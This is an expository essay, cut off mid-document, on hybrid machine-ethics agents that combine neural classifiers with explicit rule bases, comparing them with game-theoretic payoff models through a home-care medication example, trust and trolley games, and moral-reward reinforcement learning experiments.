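# Combining neural networks and explicit rules for ethical decisions in artificial agents

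## What a hybrid ethical agent is and why anyone would build one

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give computers and robots some capacity for moral decisions. Designers can program a machine to follow written principles, or they can have it learn the pattern from many judged examples. A hybrid ethical agent combines these two approaches, using a neural network to work out what kind of situation it faces and written rules to determine what it may or must do.

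A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Engineers train it by feeding it examples with known answers and adjusting the parameters until its outputs come close to those answers. A *case* is one situation together with one possible action in it. A *neural classifier* is a trained network that assigns a case to a category or gives the probability that some fact holds in it. The *rule base* is the set of explicit rules that the agent consults, including any priorities among them. People can read, debate and edit the rule base, and a program can apply it mechanically.

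### Why each part needs the other

Some rules are easy for a machine to apply. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, contrast "Obey posted speed limits" with "Never cause harm to a human being". A car can follow the first rule by comparing its speed with the limit. A machine can't apply the second until it has a way to decide whether a bruise, an insult or a skipped vitamin tablet counts as harm. Many of the rules people care about most contain similarly open-ended terms, such as "serious", "reasonable", "competent" and "likely".

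Defining the open term with further rules works badly. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, describes two problems. A machine follows its rules strictly, so the designer has to write every exception into the rule, which becomes extremely long. And if the rule is written at the wrong level of detail, the machine cannot interpret it at all. For example, a missed dose of medicine is serious if the drug prevents blood clots, unless the patient took a double dose by mistake the day before, unless the patient also has a fever. The designer would have to write out such exceptions for every drug and every patient.

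*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* separates two doubts about whether anyone can write morality down as principles. The practical doubt is that good principles may exist but be impossible to turn into a working algorithm, because applying them takes more information and computation than a machine has. The deeper doubt comes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that moral judgment does not depend on principles, since no general principle captures how the relevant factors interact. A hybrid answers the practical doubt by using a network to interpret the terms that the rules leave open, but it does much less to answer Dancy's, because its rules are still general principles.

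A classifier has the opposite defect, because it can judge an unfamiliar case but gives no reason for its verdict. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early demonstration by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, who trained a small network on 22 cases of the form "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved", each labelled permissible or not permissible, and then tested it on another 38. The network classified the new cases relatively well but could not produce a principle or rationale for any of its answers. It was also sensitive to the make-up of the training set, and a male or female bias could appear unless Jack and Jill performed exactly matching actions. I think these two findings are connected in any such system, because without a stated reason an observer cannot tell whether the verdict depended on the lives saved or on the sex of the killer.

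Wallach left open whether larger training sets would remove such biases. Later evidence suggests that size alone does not. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) reports that Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, predicted moral verdicts with high accuracy but still showed systematic biases. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model* raises a concern that matters more for safety, which is that a purely learned system is not guaranteed to follow an important principle even where that principle plainly applies.

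### Top-down and bottom-up design

The standard terms for these options come from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which sorted design strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen developed the scheme in *Moral Machines* (2009). A top-down designer starts from a stated ethical theory or set of rules, such as the Ten Commandments, Kant's categorical imperative or Asimov's laws of robotics, and works out what a computer would need to follow it. A bottom-up designer lets the behaviour emerge from learning, development or simulated evolution. According to Wallach, Franklin and Allen in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, a bottom-up project may still use a theory to specify the task, but not to determine how the system works inside.

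The distinction between top-down and bottom-up design concerns where the moral guidance comes from, so it only loosely matches the split between rules and networks. A program can extract a readable rule from examples, and the people who label a network's training cases may apply a strict principle. Tolmeijer and colleagues use "hybrid" both for systems that mix ethical theories, such as duties and a calculation of consequences, and for systems that mix top-down and bottom-up design. Only the second sense matters for the kind of agent described here.

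Wallach and Allen argue for combining learning with explicit rules largely by ruling out the alternatives. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach points out that in Asimov's stories, three simple, ranked laws lead to countless problems, for instance when two people give a robot conflicting orders. Replacing the laws with a single principle, such as maximising the general good, does not help much, because the machine would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions, and the computational load would be tremendous. Bottom-up methods rely on learning algorithms, and those of 2009 fell far short of what very young children manage. Wallach and colleagues therefore expected that designers would eventually need hybrids that keep the flexibility of learned systems while subjecting choices to top-down principles. They added that the designer must specify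 how the two processes interact, and that many agents would also need emotional and social faculties.

Some later papers give more positive reasons for building a hybrid than the argument from elimination, which does not show that the combination works. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) credits top-down methods with transparency and deductive power, and bottom-up methods with adaptability and computational efficiency. A hybrid is an attempt to keep all of these strengths. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says a hybrid is needed because an agent has to learn "soft concepts" and rigorously enforce settled constraints at the same time.

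Jahn and colleagues make an engineering argument based on what they call the flattening problem. In most current agents, a single function, the policy, turns the agent's internal state directly into an action, and that function contains everything the agent has learned about both doing its job and behaving decently. When such an agent misbehaves, nobody can tell whether it misread the situation, lacked the right norm or sacrificed the norm for better performance. Separate modules let engineers test for and fix each of these faults separately. This seems to me the strongest of the arguments, because it holds even if a flattened agent behaves as well as a modular one on average.

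The idea is about twenty years old. Allen and colleagues recount that a 2005 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence brought together a learning model based on duties, a mechanised logic of obligation, a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions and a tool for analysing rules through cases. The components of a hybrid agent existed, but mostly in separate systems. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence in 2010, Allen still judged sophisticated hybrid architectures to be a long way off.

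Language models, which learn from very large quantities of text, have since changed what the learned half of a hybrid can do, and researchers now apply the old vocabulary to them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) sorts methods of teaching these models moral values into the same three groups, and describes hybrids as balancing learned social norms against guiding principles. This use of "hybrid" is looser, because a principle can influence a model without being stored in a rule base that anyone can inspect.

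### From observation to action

Most designs with an explicit rule base fit one generic sequence:

1. **Observation.** The agent receives raw input: speech, images, sensor readings, records.
2. **Morally relevant facts.** The agent extracts the facts that its rules mention, such as that someone is in danger or that a promise was made.
3. **Applicable rules.** The agent finds the rules whose conditions those facts satisfy, and resolves any conflict between them.
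4. **Permitted actions.** The surviving rules divide the available actions into permitted and forbidden ones.
5. **Choice.** The agent picks, from the permitted actions, the one that best serves its task.

Let *o* be the observation and *pᵢ(o)* the probability the network assigns to each morally relevant fact *i*. The agent treats a fact as true when its probability reaches a threshold *θᵢ*, so the set of accepted facts is *F* = {*i* : *pᵢ(o)* ≥ *θᵢ*}. The rules turn *F* into a set of permitted actions, Perm(*F*), and the agent takes the action *a* in that set with the highest *U(a)*, where *U* measures success at the task. A flattened agent goes from *o* to an action in one step, so there is no *F* or Perm(*F*) to examine.

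Published designs divide the work in slightly different places. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, summarise one in which an agent forms beliefs about its situation, generates the possible and the desirable actions, computes which actions are ethical, and only then selects one. Jahn and colleagues likewise derive what is permitted before the agent optimises anything. The order has a point. If moral considerations entered only as one more term in *U*, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh them. (Agents that choose purely by such numbers are the payoff models of the next section.)

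Jahn and colleagues also point out a gap in the fourth step. Rules concern types of action, such as respecting privacy, while a machine executes primitive operations, such as sending a particular string of text. The system must therefore recognize the type of action as well as the situation, for example by determining that sending this string to this person would breach privacy.

### A refused dose

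Consider a home-care assistant, a device that reminds a patient to take medicines and can send messages to a nurse. One evening the patient refuses a dose. The rule base contains two rules:

- **Rule 1:** The assistant keeps a competent patient's refusal private.
- **Rule 2:** The assistant alerts a nurse if serious harm is likely.

Rule 2 has priority. Both are *default rules*, which hold unless a stronger consideration defeats them, and the *priority* determines which one prevails when they conflict. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) builds agents that use such rules to derive obligations from morally relevant facts and to rank those obligations when an agent cannot fulfil them all.

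The reason to use a network here is that it is difficult to recognise which situation has arisen. The response can be programmed directly, as the two rules above show. Yale Scientific uses a very similar case, a care robot whose patient refuses medication, as an example of a situation that designers can anticipate and program for directly.

Some of the facts need no network. The assistant can look up the name of the drug and the time of the last dose. Three others call for judgment. Did the patient refuse, or did "not now" mean "after supper"? Is the patient competent to decide, or confused tonight? And is serious harm likely if the patient misses this dose? A network can estimate each of these from the conversation, the medical record and past cases. Once the estimates have passed their thresholds, or failed to, everything that remains is rule-following. Given a refusal, there are four possibilities:

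| Patient competent? | Serious harm likely? | Rules that apply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Rule 1 | Keep the refusal private |
| Yes | Yes | Rules 1 and 2 | Alert the nurse, by priority |
| No | Yes | Rule 2 | Alert the nurse |
| No | No | None | No instruction |

Suppose the threshold for serious harm is 0.5. If the patient refuses a vitamin tablet and the network estimates the probability of serious harm at 0.02, only Rule 1 applies. The assistant may drop the subject, ask why, or offer the tablet again in an hour, whichever best serves the patient's care, but it must not message the nurse. If the patient refuses a heart medicine for the third day in a row and the estimate is 0.6, Rule 2 also applies. Rule 2 overrides Rule 1 only where the two conflict, so the assistant tells the nurse but not the patient's daughter.

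With a threshold of 0.7, the agent would have kept the refusal private on the same estimate of 0.6. "Likely" in Rule 2 has no numerical meaning until someone picks the threshold, and the people who labelled the training cases determined what "serious" means. People therefore still had to interpret these open-ended terms, but they did so outside the rule base, where a reader of the rules would not think to look.

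The table also shows what each kind of mistake can lead to. When serious harm is likely, the assistant alerts the nurse whether or not the patient is competent, so an error about competence does not affect the alert. It can still reduce the patient's privacy, because if the network wrongly judges a competent patient to be confused, Rule 1 no longer applies and no other rule stops the assistant from telling the daughter. An error about harm can prevent the alert. If the network wrongly puts the probability of serious harm at 0.1, the assistant applies Rule 1 correctly but does not alert the nurse.

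*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the criticism that some models that combine symbolic structures with learning but lack an explicit ethical theory have both the rigidity of top-down systems and the opacity of bottom-up ones. The refused-dose example supports much of this criticism. The assistant can report that it alerted the nurse because serious harm was likely and Rule 2 outranks Rule 1. This lets a relative dispute the ranking or a nurse dispute the estimate, which a bare verdict would not. But the rule base cannot explain why the estimate was 0.6. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model* claims only that its design reduces opacity to a justifiable level, and a stronger claim would be hard to defend.

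The hybrid agent is also still rigid, as the last row of the table shows. A confused patient refuses a harmless tablet, and neither rule applies. Training the network better would not help, because it has already identified the situation correctly. Someone has to notice the gap and write a third rule.

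## When payoffs are enough and when they are not

Before building a hybrid, an engineer should check whether a simpler *payoff model* would be enough. In a payoff model, each agent chooses actions solely by the numbers attached to outcomes. Such models come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. They are enough for some jobs, such as setting prices. *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI* (2017) mentions a robot at a petrol station in a price war with the station next door. The robot's options are prices and the outcomes are profits. The hard part is predicting what the other station will do, and a network that recognises broken promises would not help with that.

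Payoff models are also general. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a better planning algorithm is immediately useful for every problem that fits the standard format. They would like a similarly general theory of moral decisions, so that designers do not have to write ad hoc rules for each application. But they think ordinary payoff models get some moral cases wrong.

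Supporters of classifying cases and selecting rules claim that their approach takes account of past acts and kinds of act, does not need a complete set of payoffs, and makes it possible to state the reasons for a decision. Game theorists have a reply to each claim, and some of the replies are good.

### Game trees and moral tournaments

A *game tree* represents a situation as a sequence of choices. At each branching point, one player chooses, and each branch is an action that player can take. Each end point has a number for each player, called the *payoff*, which measures how good that outcome is for that player.

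*Backward induction* solves the tree from the end. At each of the last choices, it marks the branch that gives the player moving there the highest payoff. It then goes back one step and marks the best branch there, assuming that later players will follow the marked branches. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* applies the method to a bargaining game in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. The proposer first works out which offers the other player will accept, then chooses an offer.

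In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 2 each when they could have had 3.

The philosopher Peter Danielson used such games to study what he called *artificial morality*, a term that appears in the titles of his 1992 book and a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach. Danielson's encyclopedia entry on the subject traces the method to Robert Axelrod, who asked experts to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, did relatively well. Later researchers let strategies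 mutate and spread according to their success, or tested every possible agent up to a given level of complexity.

Danielson reports that such experiments usually make reciprocity and fairness more important and altruism less so, because altruism alone does not solve the common social dilemmas. In his early work, he expected ethics to produce cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which standard game theory considers impossible. Later authors expected less. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, and tit-for-tat is only one of them. In an equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains, each player responds optimally to what the others do. A designer can therefore use game theory to find out which moral norms are stable, but not to choose among them. Danielson also concedes the usual objection to simulations, that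 programmers build in assumptions that other people find hard to identify and criticise.

A strategy in game theory can respond to past moves, as tit-for-tat does. A self-interested player may return a favour to get another later. Returning a favour is harder to explain with a payoff model when the game has no later rounds.

### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe proposed the trust game in 1995 to measure trust and trustworthiness, according to *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020). In the version Conitzer and colleagues describe, player 1 starts with $100. She may give any part of it to the experimenter, who triples the amount and passes it to player 2. He may then return any part of what he received. If she gives $50, he receives $150. If he then returns $75, she finishes with $125 and he finishes with $75, so both do better than if she had kept her money.

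Let *y* be the amount she gives and *x* the amount he returns, where *x* lies between 0 and 3*y*. Their final amounts are:

- Player 1: *m₁* = 100 − *y* + *x*
- Player 2: *m₂* = 3*y* − *x*

Suppose each player cares only about their own money and they play once, anonymously. Player 2 moves last, and every dollar he returns costs him a dollar, so he returns nothing. Player 1 anticipates that *x* = 0, which would leave her with 100 − *y*, so she gives nothing. The prediction is $100 for her and $0 for him.

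Real people generally give money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that this is because people miscalculate, since the game is so simple. They think that many people consider it wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has trusted him, and that player 1 expects him to feel this way.

An obvious fix is to let player 2 care about player 1, which game theory allows because a payoff can include other people's welfare. Suppose player 2 wants the final amounts to be as equal as possible. After player 1 gives $50, player 2 holds $150 and she holds $50, so he returns $50 and both end with $100.

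In a different story, a lottery leaves player 1 with $50 and player 2 with $150, and he may give her as much as he likes. The possible final splits are the same as before, so any formula that uses only the final amounts must recommend the same transfer in both stories. Yet most people would judge them differently. Keeping the $150 after a lottery is ungenerous at worst, but it is a betrayal if player 1 risked her own money to make it possible.

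Conitzer and colleagues conclude that adding concern for others to the final payoffs and then solving the game as usual cannot capture betrayal. Whether player 2 ought to look after player 1's interests depends on what player 1 did and what she could have done instead, so the moral assessment has to be part of solving the game. This conclusion fits behavioural research. In Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, the economist Iris Bohnet says that people care about how outcomes came about as well as the outcomes themselves. She and Richard Zeckhauser call one result "betrayal aversion", a reluctance to trust others because they might betray that trust.

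A hybrid can easily handle the two stories if its classifier works. The classifier determines whether player 1 entrusted the money to player 2, and a rule requires people to return at least what others have entrusted to them. The rule applies after player 1's transfer but not after the lottery.

### Two ways to put betrayal into a game

One reply keeps the payoffs but changes how the game is solved. Conitzer and colleagues describe a method proposed in *An "Ethical" Game-Theoretic Solution Concept for Two-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Letchford, Conitzer and Jain, 2008). The method solves the game in the ordinary way, modifies the players' preferences based on the result, and solves it again, repeating these steps. After the modification, player 2 wants player 1 to receive at least as much as she would have in the previous solution, unless that would leave him with less than he would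 have had in that solution.

In slides with the same title as the 2017 paper, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues describe a smaller game with two drivers and one parking space. If the first driver keeps waiting for the space, she gets a payoff of 3 and the second driver gets 0. If she moves aside, he can drive past, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal the space, which gives her 0 and him 3.

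1. **Ordinary solution.** He would steal the space, because 3 is more than 1. She therefore waits, and the result is 3 for her and 0 for him.
2. **Modified preferences.** He now wants her to have at least 3, as long as he gets at least 0 himself. Driving past satisfies both conditions and stealing the space does not.
3. **New solution.** He would drive past, so she moves aside. She gets 4 and he gets 1, which is better for both of them.

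In the trust game, the same modification makes player 2 want player 1 to get back at least what she gave. If she gives $50, he returns $50 and keeps $100. But she then ends with $100 whatever she gives, so she has no reason of her own to give anything. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, argues that such ties matter because the indifferent player's choice can make a great difference to someone else. He proposes breaking them by looking at the other players' payoffs. If player 1 breaks the tie in player 2's favour, she gives the whole $100 and he ends with $200.

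The method also uses a minimal standard for what player 2 owes. He returns the $50 that she gave, whereas in the original example he returned $75, half of what he received. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) uses a third standard, under which the players should split the gain equally. Her $50 became $150, so the transfer created an extra $100, and he should return $100 so that each player gains $50. "Fair" is therefore as open-ended in a payoff model as in a written rule, and somebody has to interpret it.

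A more practical limit is that Letchford and colleagues define their concept only for two players with perfect information, who can each see everything that has happened so far. The home-care assistant has to consider a patient, a nurse and a daughter, and it often can't see whether the patient swallowed the tablet.

The other reply is to redefine the outcomes, so that "player 2 keeps $150 after a lottery" and "player 2 keeps $150 after betraying player 1" count as two outcomes, each with its own number. *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI* similarly adds a "Kantian value" to the monetary payoffs of a trust game and proposes to derive that value from experiments with people. *Prior Independent Equilibria* instead has the players play two games at once, one about money and one about conscience. How much player 1 sends then depends on what she believes about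 player 2's conscience, and it can be rational for player 2 to send money back.

Redefining outcomes answers the objection that payoffs can't represent betrayal. With enough separate outcomes, some set of numbers will reproduce any pattern of choices. But this flexibility makes the model much less informative, because the numbers now depend on a moral judgment that someone made elsewhere. A program also has to recognise a betrayal before it can apply the penalty for one. In a hybrid, the classifier does this, so a payoff model with redefined outcomes needs a classifier too.

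### The runaway train

Moral judgments seem to depend on the kind of act as well as on past acts. Most people think it immoral to harvest a healthy patient's organs to save five others, even though more people would survive. Conitzer and colleagues use the example of a runaway train to show how a game tree can leave out the kind of act entirely.

The train will certainly kill player 2, who is standing on the track. Player 1 can leave it alone or switch it to another track, where it will certainly kill player 3. With the numbers from Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues' slides, the tree has two end points:

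| Player 1's action | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Switch the train | 0 | 0 | −100 |

Swapping the names of players 2 and 3 turns each row into the other. The labels "do nothing" and "switch the train" help a human reader, but they are not formally part of the game. A method that uses only the payoffs and treats people equally therefore has no basis for preferring either action. Yet many people, including many philosophers, see a significant difference between allowing a death and causing one, and would say that switching the train is wrong.

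Conitzer and colleagues suggest a small extension in which the modeller labels one action at every decision point as "passive". The solution method can then treat harm from an active choice more severely than harm from the passive one. However, the label can be hard to assign. Suppose the home-care assistant sends the nurse a summary every evening. Leaving out tonight's refusal could count as doing nothing or as actively concealing it.

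The label also doesn't help with a second pair of descriptions in the slides, in which a doctor saves either her own patient or someone else's. Both options are active, so the relevant difference is the doctor's role, and the tree needs another label for that. Conitzer and colleagues expect that it may also need one for what people deserve, for example when one of them has a criminal conviction. Each label adds a morally relevant fact to the tree. A designer who keeps adding them will have written most of the list of facts that a classifier needs, and will still have to supply all the payoffs.

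### Numbers, rankings and reasons

Supplying the payoffs is a lot of work. Conitzer and colleagues draw a coarse version of the trust game in which player 1 can give only multiples of $50 and player 2 can return only multiples of $100. Even this version has seven possible endings and needs fourteen numbers, one per player for each ending. Those numbers are amounts of money, but for the refused dose the designer would have to put the patient's privacy, the harm from a missed tablet and the nurse's time on a common scale. The hybrid needs only a judgment of whether serious harm is likely and a ranking of Rule 2 above Rule 1.

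A common scale also settles moral conflicts without anyone discussing them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* discusses an agent on a crowded bridge that loses points for pushing people off and earns points for rescuing people from the water. The approach assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, and the numbers implicitly determine which obligation prevails. If the agent loses 10 points for a push and earns 4 for a rescue, three rescues outweigh one push, even if the designer never meant to allow that exchange. A priority between two written rules is much easier to notice and dispute.

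Ranking the rules is also a way of valuing outcomes, and a crude one. Rule 2 overrides Rule 1 whether the likely harm is a week in hospital or death, and whether the nurse learns one fact or the patient's whole history. Payoffs can represent such differences of degree. The hybrid also still needs some numbers, since the threshold for "likely" depends on an unstated judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Having fewer numbers to set makes the designer's job easier, but a ranking can't account for the size of a harm when it ought to matter.

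The claim about stated reasons needs a similar qualification. Conitzer and colleagues say that an agent should be able to explain why its actions are right, and conclude that designers should make the trained classifier interpretable. But classifiers don't necessarily provide reasons, as Guarini's network showed. In a hybrid, the stated reasons come from the rule base. Anyone can also follow backward induction step by step and see that player 1 gave nothing because player 2 would have returned nothing. A rule's advantage is that it gives the kind of reason people offer one another, such as "she trusted you with it". A payoff model can only show that one option scored higher, and the justification for the scores lies outside the model.

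### What payoff models do better

A rule base usually judges one case at a time, but people adapt to the rules. Suppose the home-care assistant alerts the nurse whenever a patient refuses heart medicine. A patient who dislikes the nurse's visits may learn to accept the tablet and hide it. Although the rule was right in each case, the assistant now has worse information. A game tree would include the patient's response, so the designer could see the problem before installing the device.

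Payoff models are also good at handling exploitation. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) aimed to build agents that cooperate with cooperators, resist exploitation by defectors, and give everyone else an incentive to cooperate. Their agents look only at the rewards they have received, and keep cooperating as long as these are as high as cooperation should produce. This works even when an agent can't observe everything its partner does, when a classifier that must recognise betrayal may lack the evidence to do so. Peysakhovich and Lerer found the strategies effective both in mathematical analysis and in experiments on games more complex than a simple payoff table. They also describe the limits of relying on consequences alone, and say that agents need to understand the intentions behind an action.

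Generosity can have a limit as well. Murray, Garg and Nagi (2020) define an equilibrium in which each player gives up at most a fixed amount, and only when others gain significantly more than that player loses. With a limit of 5, a player would accept a loss of 3 to give someone else 20, but would refuse a loss of 6. The player hopes others will return the favour and a good reputation will attract new partners. A rule such as "help others" has no such limit unless its author adds one.

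Finally, rewording a dilemma does not change its game tree. Conitzer and colleagues note that people can give consistently different responses to two descriptions of the same dilemma. A classifier trained on human judgments may learn these differences, which would help it predict what people will say but make its own judgments less coherent.

### Training agents with moral rewards

If payoffs can include moral values, a designer can try to train an agent on them directly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They used three games:

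| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 1 for the cooperator, 4 for the defector | 2 each |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 each | 2 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 1 each |
| Stag hunt | 5 each | 1 for the cooperator, 4 for the defector | 2 each |

Two agents played one of these games against each other for 10,000 rounds, and both learned as they went. Each agent could see only what the two of them had done in the previous round. At first they acted at random, and over time they relied more and more on what they had learned. The researchers tried every pairing of six types of agent and repeated each pairing 100 times. A selfish agent received its own payoff as its reward, while the other five received a reward based on a moral theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, they fared as follows against a selfish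 partner:

| Agent | Reward in each round | Result against a selfish partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | Exploited in every run |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | Exploited in every run |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating | Exploited in every run |
| Virtue-equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum | Both defect in every run |
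| Virtue-mixed | Half equality, half kindness, with kindness rescaled to a maximum of 1 | Exploited in every run |

The four types that the selfish agent exploited cooperated with one another in every run of all three games. The equality agent cooperated less reliably. In the prisoner's dilemma, two equality agents both defected in 50% of runs, and an equality agent exploited the other moral types in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, and in longer runs the agent gradually moved towards full cooperation.

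The agents' rewards explain much of the exploitation. Against a partner who defects, the utilitarian agent gets 1 + 4 = 5 for cooperating and 2 + 2 = 4 for defecting, so it maximises its reward by letting the other player exploit it. The equality agent gets 0.4 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defends itself by defecting. The mixed agent, which weights equality and kindness equally, gets 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so adding equality did not protect it.

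The deontological agent's reward penalises defection only against a partner who has just cooperated. Once the partner has defected, both actions earn 0, and under the paper's learning rule their learned values stay exactly equal. Tit-for-tat would satisfy this reward perfectly. Yet the agent kept cooperating with a selfish partner that always defected, so something other than the reward must have determined its choice, probably the way the program breaks ties. Megiddo's point about indifference applies here, since cooperating made no difference to the agent's own reward but gave its partner 4 points a round instead of 2. A written rule could have specified what to do after a defection.

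The structure of the game also affected how often agents cooperated, so some of what looks like good character in such experiments comes from the payoffs. Two selfish agents cooperated in 21% of runs of the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players, but never in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, selfish agents cooperated with most moral partners in over 55% of runs.

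Moral agents may also be less helpless in a group than the results for pairs suggest. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) found that certain types of moral agent in mixed populations could steer selfish ones towards more cooperative behaviour.

*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) presents moral rewards as a hybrid method, because a person states the principle and the agent learns how to act on it. But the trained agent has no explicit rules to consult. In the social dilemmas, each agent ends up with eight learned numbers, one for each of the two actions after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The principle influences these numbers during training and is not used afterwards.

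The same team later applied moral rewards to language models. According to *MoralReason* (2025), they wrote separate utilitarian and deontological reward functions, trained a model on game scenarios, and showed that it applied the moral framework to similar games. *MoralReason* objects that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the model had learned anything general, and that the reasoning behind a decision remains hard to interpret because the rewards apply only to the model's output. The method also needs a payoff table for each choice, and nobody has one for most of what a patient might say to a home-care assistant.

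Results from other language-model agents give some support to the first objection. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested several models in the prisoner's dilemma and in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. The researchers varied the moral setting, such as privacy protection or green production, and whether an agent risked not surviving. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. One possible reason is that the public goods game gives partial credit for partial contributions, so the researchers also calculated a score that counted only full contributions as moral. If behaviour changes this much between two standard games, good conduct in one of them is weak evidence of good conduct in a hospital or a home.

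### A game's verdict as one feature

Conitzer and colleagues think the two approaches can complement each other. They propose applying a moral solution concept, such as the one from Letchford and colleagues, to a dilemma and recording its verdict, "right" or "wrong". A classifier then receives this verdict as one feature of the case, alongside others such as the expected harm and who was at fault. The classifier learns from human judgments how much weight the verdict deserves. In the parking space case, the solution concept labels the theft "wrong", and human judges would probably agree. In the runaway train case, it cannot distinguish the two actions, so the classifier would have to rely on other features.

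This would give a hybrid some of the strategic foresight that rule bases lack, at least in cases that someone can model as a game. The trained classifier can also help improve the game-theoretic analysis. Where the classifier matches human judgments and the game's verdict does not, researchers can look for the morally relevant fact that the game leaves out and revise the solution concept to include it.

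## Choosing how to connect the network and the rules

A designer can connect a neural network and a rule base in several ways. The network can supply facts to the rules or pick the rule that applies. The rules can check the network's proposed actions or shape its training. The two parts can also evaluate the case separately, with their conclusions reconciled afterward. The choice affects which mistakes the agent can make and how easily a person can trace them.

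| Connection | What passes between the parts | Which part decides | If the network is wrong | If the rules are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network supplies facts | Facts, or their probabilities | The rules | The agent applies sound rules to a situation that doesn't exist | The agent acts badly on correct facts, and a reader can find the faulty rule |
| The network picks the rule | The name of a rule | The network | The agent follows a rule that doesn't fit the case | Every case sent to the faulty rule goes wrong |
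| The rules check the action | Proposed actions one way, permission or a block the other | The rules | The rules stop the bad actions they cover, if they have the right facts | Harmful actions get through, or the agent can't do its job |
| Both give verdicts | Two verdicts, perhaps with confidence levels | The reconciling procedure | The rules may correct the error or lose to it | The network may correct the error or lose to it |
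| The rules shape training | Penalties or labels, during training | The network | Nothing blocks the action | The network learns bad conduct, and someone has to retrain it |

One agent can use several of these connections. For example, a component that checks actions needs facts about the case, and a network often supplies them.

### Supplying facts to the rules

The home-care assistant has worked this way so far. Its network assesses the refusal, the patient's competence and the likely harm. The assistant then applies the rules to these assessments, as in GRACE, the architecture that Jahn and colleagues propose.

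People can read and correct the facts that the network passes to the rules. A nurse who knows that the doctor stopped the heart medicine yesterday can change that one fact, and the rules will give a new answer. New rules also take little work to add. Someone could write the missing rule for a confused patient who refuses a harmless tablet without retraining the network, because the network already estimates both facts.

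The drawback is that the rules receive only the facts on the list. Suppose the patient says, "Those tablets made me fall last week." If no rule mentions side effects, this information never reaches the rule base, even if the network processes the sentence perfectly.

A designer also has to make sure that the agent cannot override its rules. In *NAEL*, Lerma and Peñaloza (2025) propose an agent in which deep networks interpret sensor data and logic modules evaluate the possible actions. In their description of the architecture, the logic modules exclude actions that violate ethical principles, and the agent chooses among the rest. But in their example, where the agent divides scarce water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary, it may pick an allocation that conflicts with its short-term obligations if that allocation scores better on a measure of expected uncertainty across everyone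 affected. The rules are therefore binding only in the description of the architecture.

The water example also shows how uncertainty about facts can lead to unfair treatment. If the data from one community are very uncertain, the agent may lower that community's ethical priority. For example, a village could get less water because its sensors are broken.

### Picking the rule directly

The designer could instead collect records of what experienced nurses did, label each record with the rule the nurse followed, and train a network to predict the label. When the patient refuses the heart medicine, the network would output "Rule 2" and the assistant would alert the nurse. Nobody would have to list the relevant facts, and the network could use anything in the conversation, including the remark about falling.

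The network now selects a single rule, so the priority of Rule 2 over Rule 1 has no effect. If the network wrongly selects Rule 1, the assistant keeps the refusal private, and its log shows that it applied the rule correctly. A nurse who reads the log can see that the result was bad but can't tell whether the network misjudged the patient's competence or the harm. Adding a third rule would also require new training data, since the network has no output for it.

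This connection makes the most sense when experts agree on which rule fits a case but can't explain why. If they can explain it, the designer loses a lot by not asking for their reasons.

### Governors

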